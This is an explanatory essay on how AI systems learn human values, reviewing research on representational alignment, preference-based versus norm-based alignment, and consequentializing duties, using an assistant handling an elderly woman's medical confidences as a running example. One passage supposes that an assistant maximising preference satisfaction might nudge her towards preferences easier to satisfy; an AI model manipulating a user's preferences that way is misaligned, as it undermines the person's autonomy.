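A single number for a whole set of items doesn't show where a model and people disagree. If an assistant completely misplaces one action out of 50, only 49 of the 1,225 pairs change, and that action might be the one Maria cares about most. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that models agreed with people much more about items within a category than about items from different categories, a difference that one overall correlation would hide.

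The measure also differs from item-by-item agreement. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), language models' ratings of sentences matched people's fairly well, but their patterns of similarity between sentences matched people's much less. So an assistant could agree with Maria about every action she has rated and still draw different lessons from her ratings.

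*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* points out that studies correlating representations mainly establish whether the representations overlap, not which properties they have in common. Such studies also can't establish concept alignment, which requires the two systems' concepts to refer to the same things in the world. Finally, the similarity between actions doesn't determine which are good, so two people who agree perfectly about which actions are alike may still disagree about which are right.

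### How similarity affects a prediction

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023; final version 2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths worked out how much worse a learner does when its similarity judgments differ from its teacher's. Their learner uses Gaussian process regression, which treats similarity as covariance and so predicts a new action's score from the scores of similar actions.

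In the simplest case, a person has rated two actions, with scores $y_0$ and $y_1$, and the learner has to predict the score of a third. The new action has similarity $c_g$ to each of the rated ones, the rated ones have similarity $c_p$ to each other, and $s$ is the variance of each score. The prediction is a weighted sum, $w_0y_0 + w_1y_1$, and the method chooses the weights by solving two equations:

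$$s\,w_0 + c_p\,w_1 = c_g \qquad\quad c_p\,w_0 + s\,w_1 = c_g$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two weights are equal, unless the rated actions are indistinguishable. Each weight is therefore $c_g/(s+c_p)$, and the predicted score is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{s+c_p}$$

Suppose the assistant has told Maria's daughter about a skipped pill, which Maria scored at −40 relative to neutral, and told a neighbour about a hospital appointment, which she scored at −60. It is now deciding whether to tell Maria's sister about a fall. Let $c_p = 0.2$ and $s = 1$. An assistant that gives the new action a similarity of 0.6 to each of the old ones predicts a score of 0.6 × (−100) / 1.2 = −50, while one that gives it a similarity of 0.3 predicts −25. If the message has a practical benefit of 30, the first assistant keeps quiet and the second tells the sister, although both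 have had the same feedback.

The similarity $c_p$ appears in the denominator because two similar examples partly repeat each other. Mistakes about $c_p$ matter less than mistakes about $c_g$. If the first assistant raises $c_p$ by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, its prediction moves by 10, from −50 to −40, whereas lowering $c_g$ by 0.3 moved it by 25. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a learner most needs to agree with people about how new actions relate to familiar ones.

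More ratings of old actions don't necessarily fix a mistake about the new one. With $n$ rated actions that are all equally similar to one another, and a variance of 1, the same reasoning gives

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g \sum_i y_i}{1+(n-1)\,c_p}$$

An assistant that halves $c_g$ therefore halves its prediction, however many actions Maria has rated. (The general formula printed in the paper is different and doesn't reduce to the paper's own result for two examples, so it seems to contain an algebraic slip. The conclusion about new and familiar actions survives the correction.)

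The paper also relates the size of such mistakes to the overall correlation $\rho$. If the teacher's and learner's similarities have the same average and the same spread $\sigma$, the typical gap between corresponding entries is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The gap grows quickly as the correlation drops from 1. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about a third of its value at zero correlation, and at 0.4 it is more than three quarters. By this formula, moderately aligned representations are not much better than unrelated ones, at least if the disagreements are spread evenly over the pairs.

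### A simulation, and when similarity does harm

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation, where they gave 50 imaginary actions random moral scores between −3 and 3. At each step, the learner chose one of ten actions and received that action's score plus random noise. It used Thompson sampling, which means it drew one plausible score for each action from its current beliefs and took the action with the highest draw. As a result, it occasionally tried actions whose scores were still uncertain.

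A perfectly aligned learner started with the correct similarities, which the researchers calculated as $6 - |m_i - m_j|$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the moral scores of the two actions. To make a learner less aligned, they replaced some of the scores with random numbers before calculating the similarities. Over more than 2,300 runs with three types of learner, alignment correlated positively with average reward (0.65 to 0.75) and negatively with the number of immoral choices (−0.70 to −0.80).

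Below a certain level of alignment, the learners did worse than a simple baseline that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately. To see how the formula can produce this result, suppose Maria gives +60 to "tell my daughter I'm well", and the assistant gives "tell my daughter I skipped a pill" a similarity of 0.9 to it because both are messages to the daughter. From this one example, the assistant predicts 0.9 × 60 = +54 for an action that Maria would score at −40. An assistant that ignored similarity would have had no basis for predicting a score for that action.

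The strong correlations in the simulation are not surprising, because the "perfect" similarities come from the moral scores themselves. Anyone who knows the exact gaps between all 50 scores needs only two of the scores to work out the other 48. The simulation therefore measures how quickly a learner's performance drops as those similarities are corrupted. It doesn't show that the scores can be worked out from ordinary human judgments of similarity.

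### Testing with human judgments

The experiment with real judgments is more informative. Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from the justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios. The actions include refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and asking a police officer for directions. Online, 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales. The researchers call all ten "human values", though the list includes difficulty and popularity as well as morality and honesty.

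The representations came from about twenty language models. Most of these models turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and the researchers used the distance between two lists to measure how similar two actions were. With the GPT models, they asked directly how related the two actions were. The match with human similarity judgments ranged from 0.063 to 0.396, and GPT-4 scored highest.

The researchers froze these similarities, so the learner could learn only how to map representations to scores. It spent 1,000 steps choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving feedback, then chose among the 25 it hadn't seen. A choice counted as bad if people had scored the action below 50.

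The following table shows how a model's alignment with people correlates with the learner's results. If alignment helps, the correlation should be positive for the average score and negative for bad choices.

| Value | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on unseen actions | Bad choices on unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
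| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten values, learners with better-aligned representations tended to make better choices among unseen actions. The effect was weaker during learning, which makes sense because a learner with 1,000 tries at 25 actions can remember which ones went well. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the better-aligned learners made more bad choices at this stage. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices scored just below 50, while choices with very low scores became rarer.

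Difficulty is the one case where better-aligned representations didn't help the learner predict how people would judge an unseen action. The correlation even has the wrong sign, though Wynn and colleagues describe the result as not statistically significant. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on individual ability for people to agree on it. Another possible reason is that people don't think about difficulty when they compare refusing to pay a taxi driver with stealing a quarter. Similarity judgments always depend on which features someone has in mind, and one similarity matrix can't capture all of them.

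The paper's appendix also contains a good test of the theory. If agreement about how new actions relate to familiar ones matters most, then alignment on pairs of one familiar and one new action should predict success better than alignment on pairs of familiar actions. It did for nine of the ten values. For average morality scores on unseen actions, the correlation was 0.77 for mixed pairs and 0.50 for familiar pairs. Part of the difference may be because there are 625 mixed pairs and only 300 familiar ones, which makes the mixed-pair measure less noisy.

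### Human-like or suited to the task?

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each action's moral score with a trivial quantity, the number of characters in its description. They also built a second set of similarities, in which two actions are alike if their descriptions are about the same length.

| Similarities from | Score to learn | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on unseen actions | Bad choices on unseen actions |
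|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human judgments | Text length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

Human similarities were far better for learning morality, and length similarities were better for learning length as long as feedback continued. So human-like representations aren't better for every task, but they help when what is being learned varies along the lines by which people group actions. The last row fits the theory poorly, because similarities taken directly from the scores did badly on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that the learner using those similarities had results that depended heavily on which 25 actions it had practised on, and that it usually did as well as the other learner or better.

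Human similarities didn't guarantee success with values either. A learner that used them still made about 410 bad choices among unseen actions when learning compassion, compared with 562 for text length.

The simulation's circularity may also be present here in a milder form. People who rate how similar two actions are may partly be rating whether both are wrong, especially when many of the actions are about fairness and desert. Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each language model's similarities towards the human ones, and every model's results improved. This is better evidence than a correlation, because only the similarities changed. But it doesn't show whether the improvement came from human concepts in general or from moral judgments already in the similarity ratings.

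The sample is also narrow. The respondents were English-speaking internet users in the United States. About twenty of them rated each value, and the researchers averaged their answers. Maria may not share the average respondent's idea of loyalty, and a representation that suits the average respondent could make her values slower to learn.

Wynn and colleagues report that nearly all the correlations are significant at $p < 0.0001$, but a correlation of 0.36 across only twenty models would not reach that level. The tests apparently count many runs of the same model as separate observations. Many of the models are also closely related and come from one software library. The results are therefore good evidence about these models but weaker evidence about other models.

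The effect nearly disappeared when nine chatbots, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Gemma models, saw the earlier rewards as text and chose the next action themselves. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice in the whole process. Representational alignment correlated only weakly with average reward (0.1) and with immoral choices (−0.16). The researchers attributed this to a ceiling effect, because the models had already been trained extensively on human preferences and had little left to learn about acts such as stealing from shopkeepers. A fair test with current models would need harder cases, such as whether Maria would mind her daughter working out the truth from a pharmacy bill.

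No direct replication with newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the closest recent work, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time. The effects spread more to values with similar representations inside the model (a correlation of 0.45), while the similarity of the values' written descriptions predicted almost none of the spread (0.05). This supports the general idea that learners generalize between things they represent as similar, but the team didn't test whether more human-like representations would improve that generalization.

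### Evidence from vision

Vision research offers much more data, though about objects rather than values. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a teacher who describes a new object only by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat or a chair?" If the student's similarities disagree with the teacher's on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such questions, each answer is like a bit sent down a noisy line. It carries

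$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of information. With 10 per cent disagreement, $C$ is about 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. With 30 per cent it needs more than eight times as many, and with 50 per cent the answers are useless. Beyond that, things improve again. A student who knows that it disagrees with the teacher 90 per cent of the time can reverse every answer and do as well as one who disagrees 10 per cent of the time.

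This predicts that performance follows a U-shaped curve as alignment increases, with moderately aligned models doing worst. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern when they compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most aligned models were best at few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples) and at recognising natural photographs that most models get wrong. By one of the alignment measures, the five most aligned models identified 60 per cent of these photographs, the five nearest the average 10 per cent, and the five least aligned 31 per cent.

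Reversed similarities may not explain why the least aligned models do well, however. A model that organises images in a way unrelated to how people do would agree with them about half the time, which is the bottom of the theoretical curve. Models in the BEiT family had very low alignment but still learned new categories well, perhaps because of their training. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

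They also found that alignment explains only about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from one example. It predicted less for images less like those used to measure it, such as pictures of clothing, and even less for handwritten digits. If values behave in the same way, a good match on everyday objects would be poor evidence that an assistant understands confidences. That evidence would have to come from measuring similarity between actions that involve confidences.

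Since models differ in many ways besides alignment, comparing them can't establish that alignment causes the benefits. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the representations instead. They started from human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people pick which of three images fits least well. They trained a "teacher" network to imitate these answers, used it to label a much larger set of images, and then retrained several existing vision models with those labels.

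The original models were good at telling similar things apart but bad at broad categories. One represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of similarities in texture, colour or background. After retraining, lizards moved closer to other animals. On new odd-one-out questions about broad categories, the original models matched the majority human answer between 36 and 57 per cent of the time, and the retrained ones between 66 and 69 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and individual people matched each other about 62 per cent of the time.

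The retrained models also did better at tasks they had not been trained on. With a single example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On the difficult natural photographs, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like, in that they were less sure about the broad-category questions that people took longer to answer. This could be useful for an assistant that should ask Maria when a case is hard, but nobody has shown that it carries over from recognising images to handling confidential information.

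This is the strongest evidence that making representations more human-like helps machines learn human categories from few examples. It makes the finding about values more believable, because learning which actions count as betrayals also involves extending a human category to new cases. But people agree less about what counts as betrayal than about what counts as a lizard, on which they largely agree.

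### What a robot must be able to represent

Alignment can be defined in ways other than a correlation between similarities, and another definition may be better for an agent that has to learn what somebody wants. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots learn representations. They argue that many failures happen because a person judges the robot's behaviour by one set of features and the robot interprets that judgment with another.

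In their example, a robot carries a mug of coffee, and its user cares about efficiency, the angle of the mug and its distance from her belongings. Suppose the robot doesn't represent the angle. When she corrects it for tilting the mug near her laptop, it can only infer that the mug was too close to the laptop. It learns the wrong reward function from a valid correction, and will keep tilting the mug elsewhere.

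Bobu and colleagues therefore measure alignment by how easily the human's representation can be recovered from the robot's:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R - \phi_H \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

Here $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ are the robot's and the human's representations of the same situation. The first term is the total error, over all situations, that remains after the best linear transformation $F$ from one to the other. The second term penalises the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, with weight $\lambda$, because irrelevant features, such as the colour of the mug, can lead the robot to learn accidental patterns.

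This measure treats extra and missing features differently. A robot that represents everything the user notices and a few other things gets a small penalty, but a robot that lacks one of her features can never make up for it. With a correlation, the extra features could lower the score just as much as the missing one. The asymmetric measure seems closer to what matters for Maria's assistant, whose concepts must be at least as fine as hers but don't have to be identical.

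The review found that more structured representations improve alignment but take more human effort, since somebody has to list the features, label examples or design practice tasks. Bobu and colleagues offer a framework and an argument here rather than a new experiment, so they don't estimate how much a robot gains.

### Predicting a value and acting on it

In the experiments with frozen representations, better predictions automatically led to better behaviour because Wynn and colleagues wrote a rule that made the learner pick actions with high predicted scores. The experiments support the claim that a learner with more human-like similarities usually needs less feedback to predict what people would approve of, especially for actions it hasn't tried. They can't show whether a system would act on such predictions without that rule. Soares described this gap between learning a value and acting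 on it.

The chatbot results don't fill this gap. The researchers told the models to choose actions "to get the maximum reward" and showed them the rewards so far. A model that avoided stealing may have done so because it predicted a low reward, or because its earlier training had already made it avoid stealing. Researchers could separate these explanations by rewarding the immoral actions and seeing which models switched to them.

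A further limitation is that the learners had to predict only a single score between 0 and 100 for each action. The list includes refusing to pay a taxi driver and stamping on the vegetables in one's own garden, and people might give both a low score. The score would not show that the taxi driver has a right to the fare and could demand it even from a passenger who would much rather keep the money.

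## Are human norms more than preferences?

Much work on value learning treats what people value as a set of preferences, meaning rankings of some options above others, which leaves no obvious place for the taxi driver's right to the fare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and attribute four claims to it:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
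- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and engineers should design AI systems to that standard.
- To align a system with one person, make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- To align it with many people, make it satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

These claims don't add up to a single theory, but most approaches to alignment rely on at least two of them.

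### Values that don't fit on one scale

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. People's preferences often have gaps where neither is true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a materially secure country without political freedom. Similarly, Maria may be unable to choose between keeping her flat and moving in with her daughter. Adding a new kettle to the flat wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two options were exactly equal.

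The usual argument that rational agents can't have such gaps is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose Maria has the flat with the new kettle. She has no preference between that and her daughter's house, so she swaps. She also has no preference between the house and the flat without the kettle, so she swaps again. She has now lost the kettle and gained nothing in return.

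Thornley and Petersen, whom the paper cites, block the argument with a rule against accepting any option worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, Maria refuses the second swap. The rule makes her choice depend on her history, since someone who had lived in the house from the start would make no mistake by taking the flat without the kettle. Defenders of the money pump reply that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. The dispute isn't settled, but it shows that expected utility theory is not the only serious account of rational choice.

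This matters in practice because an assistant with a complete ranking of Maria's options could steer her towards one home before she has formed a preference.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Even where Maria has a preference, it shows only that she ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice. In their three-stage model, Maria first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her, such as privacy, health and her daughter's peace of mind. She then weighs these evaluations against each other for the situation she is in, if she can, and finally chooses.

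Suppose Maria asks an assistant not to tell her daughter that she skipped a pill. If the assistant stores the request without the reason, it won't know when the request still applies. Maria would probably want the same thing next month if she hates being supervised, but she may not if she asked only because her daughter was about to go on holiday.

The assistant still needs a planner to infer values from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest "resource rationality", the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. If Maria forgot a pill before she was fully awake, the assistant would then see this as a by-product of saving effort rather than a wish to skip it. They think this assumption might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which a preference for simple explanations could not. It excludes the mirror-image Maria, but only by assuming that people mostly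 try to do well by their own values. That is a normative assumption like the others, though a good deal of psychology supports it.

### Standards that belong to a role

Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, and get used to bad circumstances. After a year of seeing few visitors, Maria might stop wanting any, and it isn't obvious whether an assistant should serve the preference she has now or the one she had before. If the assistant's only goal is to maximise the satisfaction of her preferences, it may achieve this partly by nudging her towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

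Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a system with the standards of its role rather than with human preferences. They point out that developers already do something like this. The raters who compare a chatbot's replies are usually judging which reply is more helpful or less harmful, not reporting what they want for themselves, so their preferences serve as evidence about a standard.

For a general-purpose assistant, the paper suggests that the standard includes:

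- admitting uncertainty about what the person values
- leaving hard choices to the person instead of pretending to know the best option
- respecting the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and letting them change without manipulation
- respecting other people, and refusing to harm them.

This list is sensible, but it doesn't settle Maria's case. Her health might be one of the values that take priority over her request, or her independence might be the value behind the request. The assistant's role is also unclear. A friend would probably keep quiet about a missed pill, while a nurse might have to record it, and somebody has to decide which of them the assistant should resemble.

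### Norms that people could agree to

When a choice affects several people, the preferentist answer is to add up their preferences. The main theoretical support comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everybody has the same beliefs, that the people and the machine all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

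$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Suppose Maria has three children, and telling them about the pill is worth −10 to her and +4 to each of them. With equal weights the total is +2, so the assistant tells them.

Combining everyone's preferences, like averaging two accounts of one person's values, requires a common unit that utility theory doesn't supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that inferring and optimising everyone's preferences would take an impossible amount of computation, that no company or government has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and that such a planner would concentrate enormous power. Even modest forms of aggregation can go wrong. If most raters don't notice some kind of discrimination, a system trained on their pooled ratings probably won't avoid it.

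Their contractualist alternative is that systems should follow norms that the affected parties could agree to on fair terms. They favour a demanding version, in which a norm must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Maria could reasonably reject a rule that assistants report every missed dose, because she would lose her privacy so that her children could worry slightly less. Her daughter could reject a rule of absolute secrecy, because it might let her mother die. A rule that assistants keep confidences unless someone's life is in serious danger seems easier to justify to both. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's form of contractualism, each child can object only on their own behalf, so three small complaints don't add up to a large one.

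People may disagree about which norms a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it can follow norms people *would* agree to, and that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own system. Neither reply helps Maria's family much, because one message affects all of them, and relatives who disagree about the norm will probably also disagree about what a reasonable person would accept. The paper argues more convincingly that people will agree on a few principles more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

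### Right, good, fitting, and reasons

"Norms" and "values" cover several kinds of judgment that work in different ways. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish four main kinds, drawing on recent philosophy. Suppose Maria has skipped a vitamin tablet:

| Kind of judgment | Typical words | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required, forbidden, permitted | Telling the daughter would be wrong |
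| Evaluative | good, bad, better, worse | Asking Maria again would be better than saying nothing |
| Fittingness | fitting, justified, appropriate | Silence is fitting if the assistant keeps quiet because Maria asked it to, but not if it does so to save battery |
| Reasons | a reason for, a reason against | Maria's request is a reason against telling, and her daughter's worry is a reason for it |

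Goodness comes in degrees and has a neutral point, whereas an act is either right or wrong. A numerical score therefore resembles goodness more than rightness. Fittingness depends on why the agent responds as it does. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, someone who gives to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, and someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes doesn't. Training that scores only conduct would score both donors the same. An agent can satisfy this kind of norm only if its decision procedure includes the right considerations.

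A reason contributes to a verdict but doesn't settle it. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and sees a child drowning on the way. Taking everything relevant into account, the verdict is that saving the child is right. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why the person should apologise to the friend afterwards.

If Maria skips insulin instead of a vitamin, telling her daughter may be right overall. Maria's request for confidentiality still counts, which is why the assistant should tell the daughter no more than necessary and let Maria know that it has done so. A single score doesn't capture these duties. Suppose telling the daughter scores +30 for health and −10 for the broken confidence, a total of 20. Passing on good news that Maria wanted shared might also score 20, but the assistant owes her an explanation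 only in the insulin case.

Knoks and Slavkovik find the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, which attaches one reward to each action in a state. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, and it may not always be possible to add up a promise and a harm. They discuss an experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues taught the video-game character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, as a stand-in for ethical behaviour. The reward learned from demonstrations combined points for eating dots with penalties for eating ghosts, so it didn't separate the "moral" consideration from the aim of winning. A fixed ranking of values doesn't solve the problem either, because a promise can matter less than a child's life but more than a child's ice cream.

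The distinction between reasons and verdicts also helps an assistant explain its behavior. It can say that it stayed silent because Maria asked it to. A utilitarian and a Kantian would explain differently why her request is a reason, but designers who disagree about that can still agree that the request counts. Philosophers dispute much of this scheme, including whether reasons are more basic than the other categories, but an engineer can use the distinctions without resolving those disputes.

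### Shared judgments that keep changing

An assistant cannot learn from any of this which norms the people around it hold. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that engineers look for norms in the wrong place, since they usually extract preferences from individuals or principles from a document and put them into a model. She thinks norms come from a social process in which members of a group settle what is acceptable and criticise or punish those who ignore it. She calls the structures behind this process institutions, which include courts and legislatures but also informal practices, such as colleagues discussing whether it was all right to leave the milk out.

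A stored set of norms goes out of date because institutions and behaviour keep changing. Hadfield mentions how quickly expectations about masks shifted during the COVID pandemic. She wants agents to have "normative competence", a general ability to work out what a group currently accepts. A robot trained only to move boxes across a room has no reason to avoid a vase that appears in its way. A worker paid by the box will walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker can predict how an employer and other people would react if it broke.

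An audience member asked Hadfield whether engineers could extract the model of these norms that each person already has. She agreed that people have such a model and that an agent needs one too, but said the agent must also keep observing. Her point is a good argument against training a system only once. It is a weaker argument against retraining often, and matters less for norms that change slowly, as the norm of keeping confidences probably does.

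Her account also leaves open whether a group's norms are right, as she acknowledges. By "normative" she means only a group's labelling of acts as acceptable or not, and she says she is trying to predict those labels. If everyone in Maria's family thinks it normal to report on elderly relatives, a perfectly competent assistant would learn to report on her. An assistant applying the contractualist test would at least have to consider whether Maria could reasonably object.

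### Can agents learn local norms?

Hadfield's group has tested whether language models can learn a community's norms. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) places an agent built on GPT-4 in a simulated village where people harvest fruit. Chieftains announce which fruit to pick, and villagers with fixed behaviour criticise anyone who picks the wrong one. The agent's only instruction is to be a good citizen, and it has to find out which chieftain, if any, the villagers follow.

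Some of the newcomers had a "normative module". Before a newcomer acted, the module predicted whether the community and each chieftain would criticise the action. A standard learning algorithm then reduced the weight of chieftains whose judgments didn't match the community's. If each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, for instance, three mismatches would reduce it to an eighth.

When there was one chieftain and the villagers ignored her, the newcomer with the module wrongly obeyed her if it had only one villager to learn from. With five villagers, it had almost stopped obeying her, while the newcomer without the module still obeyed her much of the time. When there were several chieftains and the villagers followed one of them, the newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the newcomer without it often failed to settle on that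 fruit.

Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and the villagers all agreed with one another. The researchers also told the agents that the village does better when everyone picks the same fruit, but did not build this benefit into the simulation. The results therefore show that attention to criticism helps an agent conform, but not that conforming made anyone better off.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of newer models, with no chieftain to consult. It puts a newcomer into a place such as a café or a clothes shop with up to nine other agents and a hidden norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that models can't recall them from training. Some forbid using a particular door, and others set the shape of a queue or who may take which seat. The newcomer can break the norm, but everyone then sees a red cross on the newcomer. After 200 steps, the newcomer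 has to complete new tasks using what it has learned.

Claude Opus 5 finished the task without breaking the norm in 55.3 per cent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7 per cent of trials, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than obeying it. People reached 88 per cent, but this figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows only that the tasks are possible.

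The models learned mostly from their own violations. They learned less from seeing others punished, and hardly anything from seeing others behave acceptably. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without punishment, but gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself. An assistant that learned this way might have to reveal something Maria told it in confidence before it understood that it should keep such things private.

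Training on related norms raised a small model's success rate from 0 to only 13.7 per cent, and the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. Li and colleagues kept each norm fixed throughout a trial, so they didn't test the ability to keep up with changing norms, which Hadfield considers most important.

### The case for preferences

Existing norms might not fit an agent even if it learned them perfectly. They suit people, who forget things, get tired and see only part of what goes on. A neighbour may mention that Maria looked unwell on Tuesday, but it is less clear that the same permission should cover a machine that records every pill she takes. If AI changes the economy quickly, many situations may have no established role to consult, and people might not have time to negotiate new ones. Introducing AI gradually into familiar roles would give them more time, but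 nobody can guarantee that this will happen. Preferences have a similar problem, since people rarely have settled preferences about things they have never encountered.

Norms also need interpretation. If Maria asks an assistant not to tell her daughter something and it tells her son-in-law, it has followed her instruction literally. To see why this is wrong, it has to understand what she wanted to protect, so learning norms doesn't avoid the difficulties of learning values.

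The mathematical theory of preferences is more developed than that of norms. Expected utility theory gives exact results about when an assistant should ask a question or accept being switched off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that methods for reaching agreement on norms still lack a general theory. They also accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks, such as planning a journey, where people are willing to trade time against comfort.

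A preference can be about anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a typical reward function scores one state and action at a time and can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether today's act breaks a promise depends on what happened earlier. But a utility function over whole histories can express this, as they acknowledge, and could also score whether the assistant consulted Maria first. However, allowing such functions makes it even harder to infer the correct one from behaviour.

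Someone who thinks norms are just preferences can say that a good passenger prefers histories in which the driver gets paid. But if the passenger has no such preference, a machine that learned only what the passenger wants would miss the driver's right to be paid. Its designers could still make unpaid fares count against an outcome in the machine's utility function, provided that a right remains a right when weighed against other terms.

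## Can duties and rights be written as a utility function?

A utility function can rank outcomes by anything that distinguishes them, including who broke a promise and who went unpaid. Some philosophers conclude that for every plausible moral theory, however strict its duties, outcomes can be ranked so that an agent who always brings about the highest-ranked outcome available does exactly what the theory requires. They call constructing such a ranking "consequentializing", after consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act is right if its outcome is the best available. If they are right, an ordinary utility maximiser could follow any of these theories, and engineers would only have to choose its utility function.

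### Turning a duty into a ranking

In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) takes whatever a theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and makes it relevant to how outcomes rank. James Dreier had earlier applied the same idea to promises: if a theory forbids breaking them, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. The outcome therefore has to include the act itself as well as its effects, so "the daughter knows" and "the daughter knows because the assistant broke its word" are different outcomes.

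Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory, but *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that it fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version of the recipe, which in every situation ranks the outcomes of acts the theory permits above the outcomes of acts it forbids. The ranking matches the theory's verdicts because it was built from them.

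Philosophers write duties and rights as a utility function for different reasons. Some find it hard to believe that producing the best outcome could ever be wrong, but can't accept what utilitarianism says about killing one person for a slightly larger sum of pleasure. Dreier thinks that two theories that give the same verdicts are one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar's reason is the closest to an engineer's. A ranking lets him use decision theory to work out what a duty requires when an act's outcome is uncertain.

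### One broken promise against two

Suppose the assistant has promised Maria not to tell her daughter about the skipped pill. Two neighbours have made the same promise, but each will tell the daughter tonight unless she already knows. If the assistant tells her first, it breaks its own promise but prevents both neighbours from breaking theirs. Most people think it should keep its promise anyway.

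| | Every broken promise counts −1 | Its own counts −5, other people's −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | −1 | −5 |
| Keep quiet | −2 | −2 |

The assistant breaks its promise if all broken promises carry the same penalty, but keeps quiet if the penalty for breaking its own is larger. The usual defence of the larger penalty, given in the encyclopedia, is that agents have a special responsibility for their own promises. Each neighbour would need a different utility function, with the −5 attached to that neighbour's own promise.

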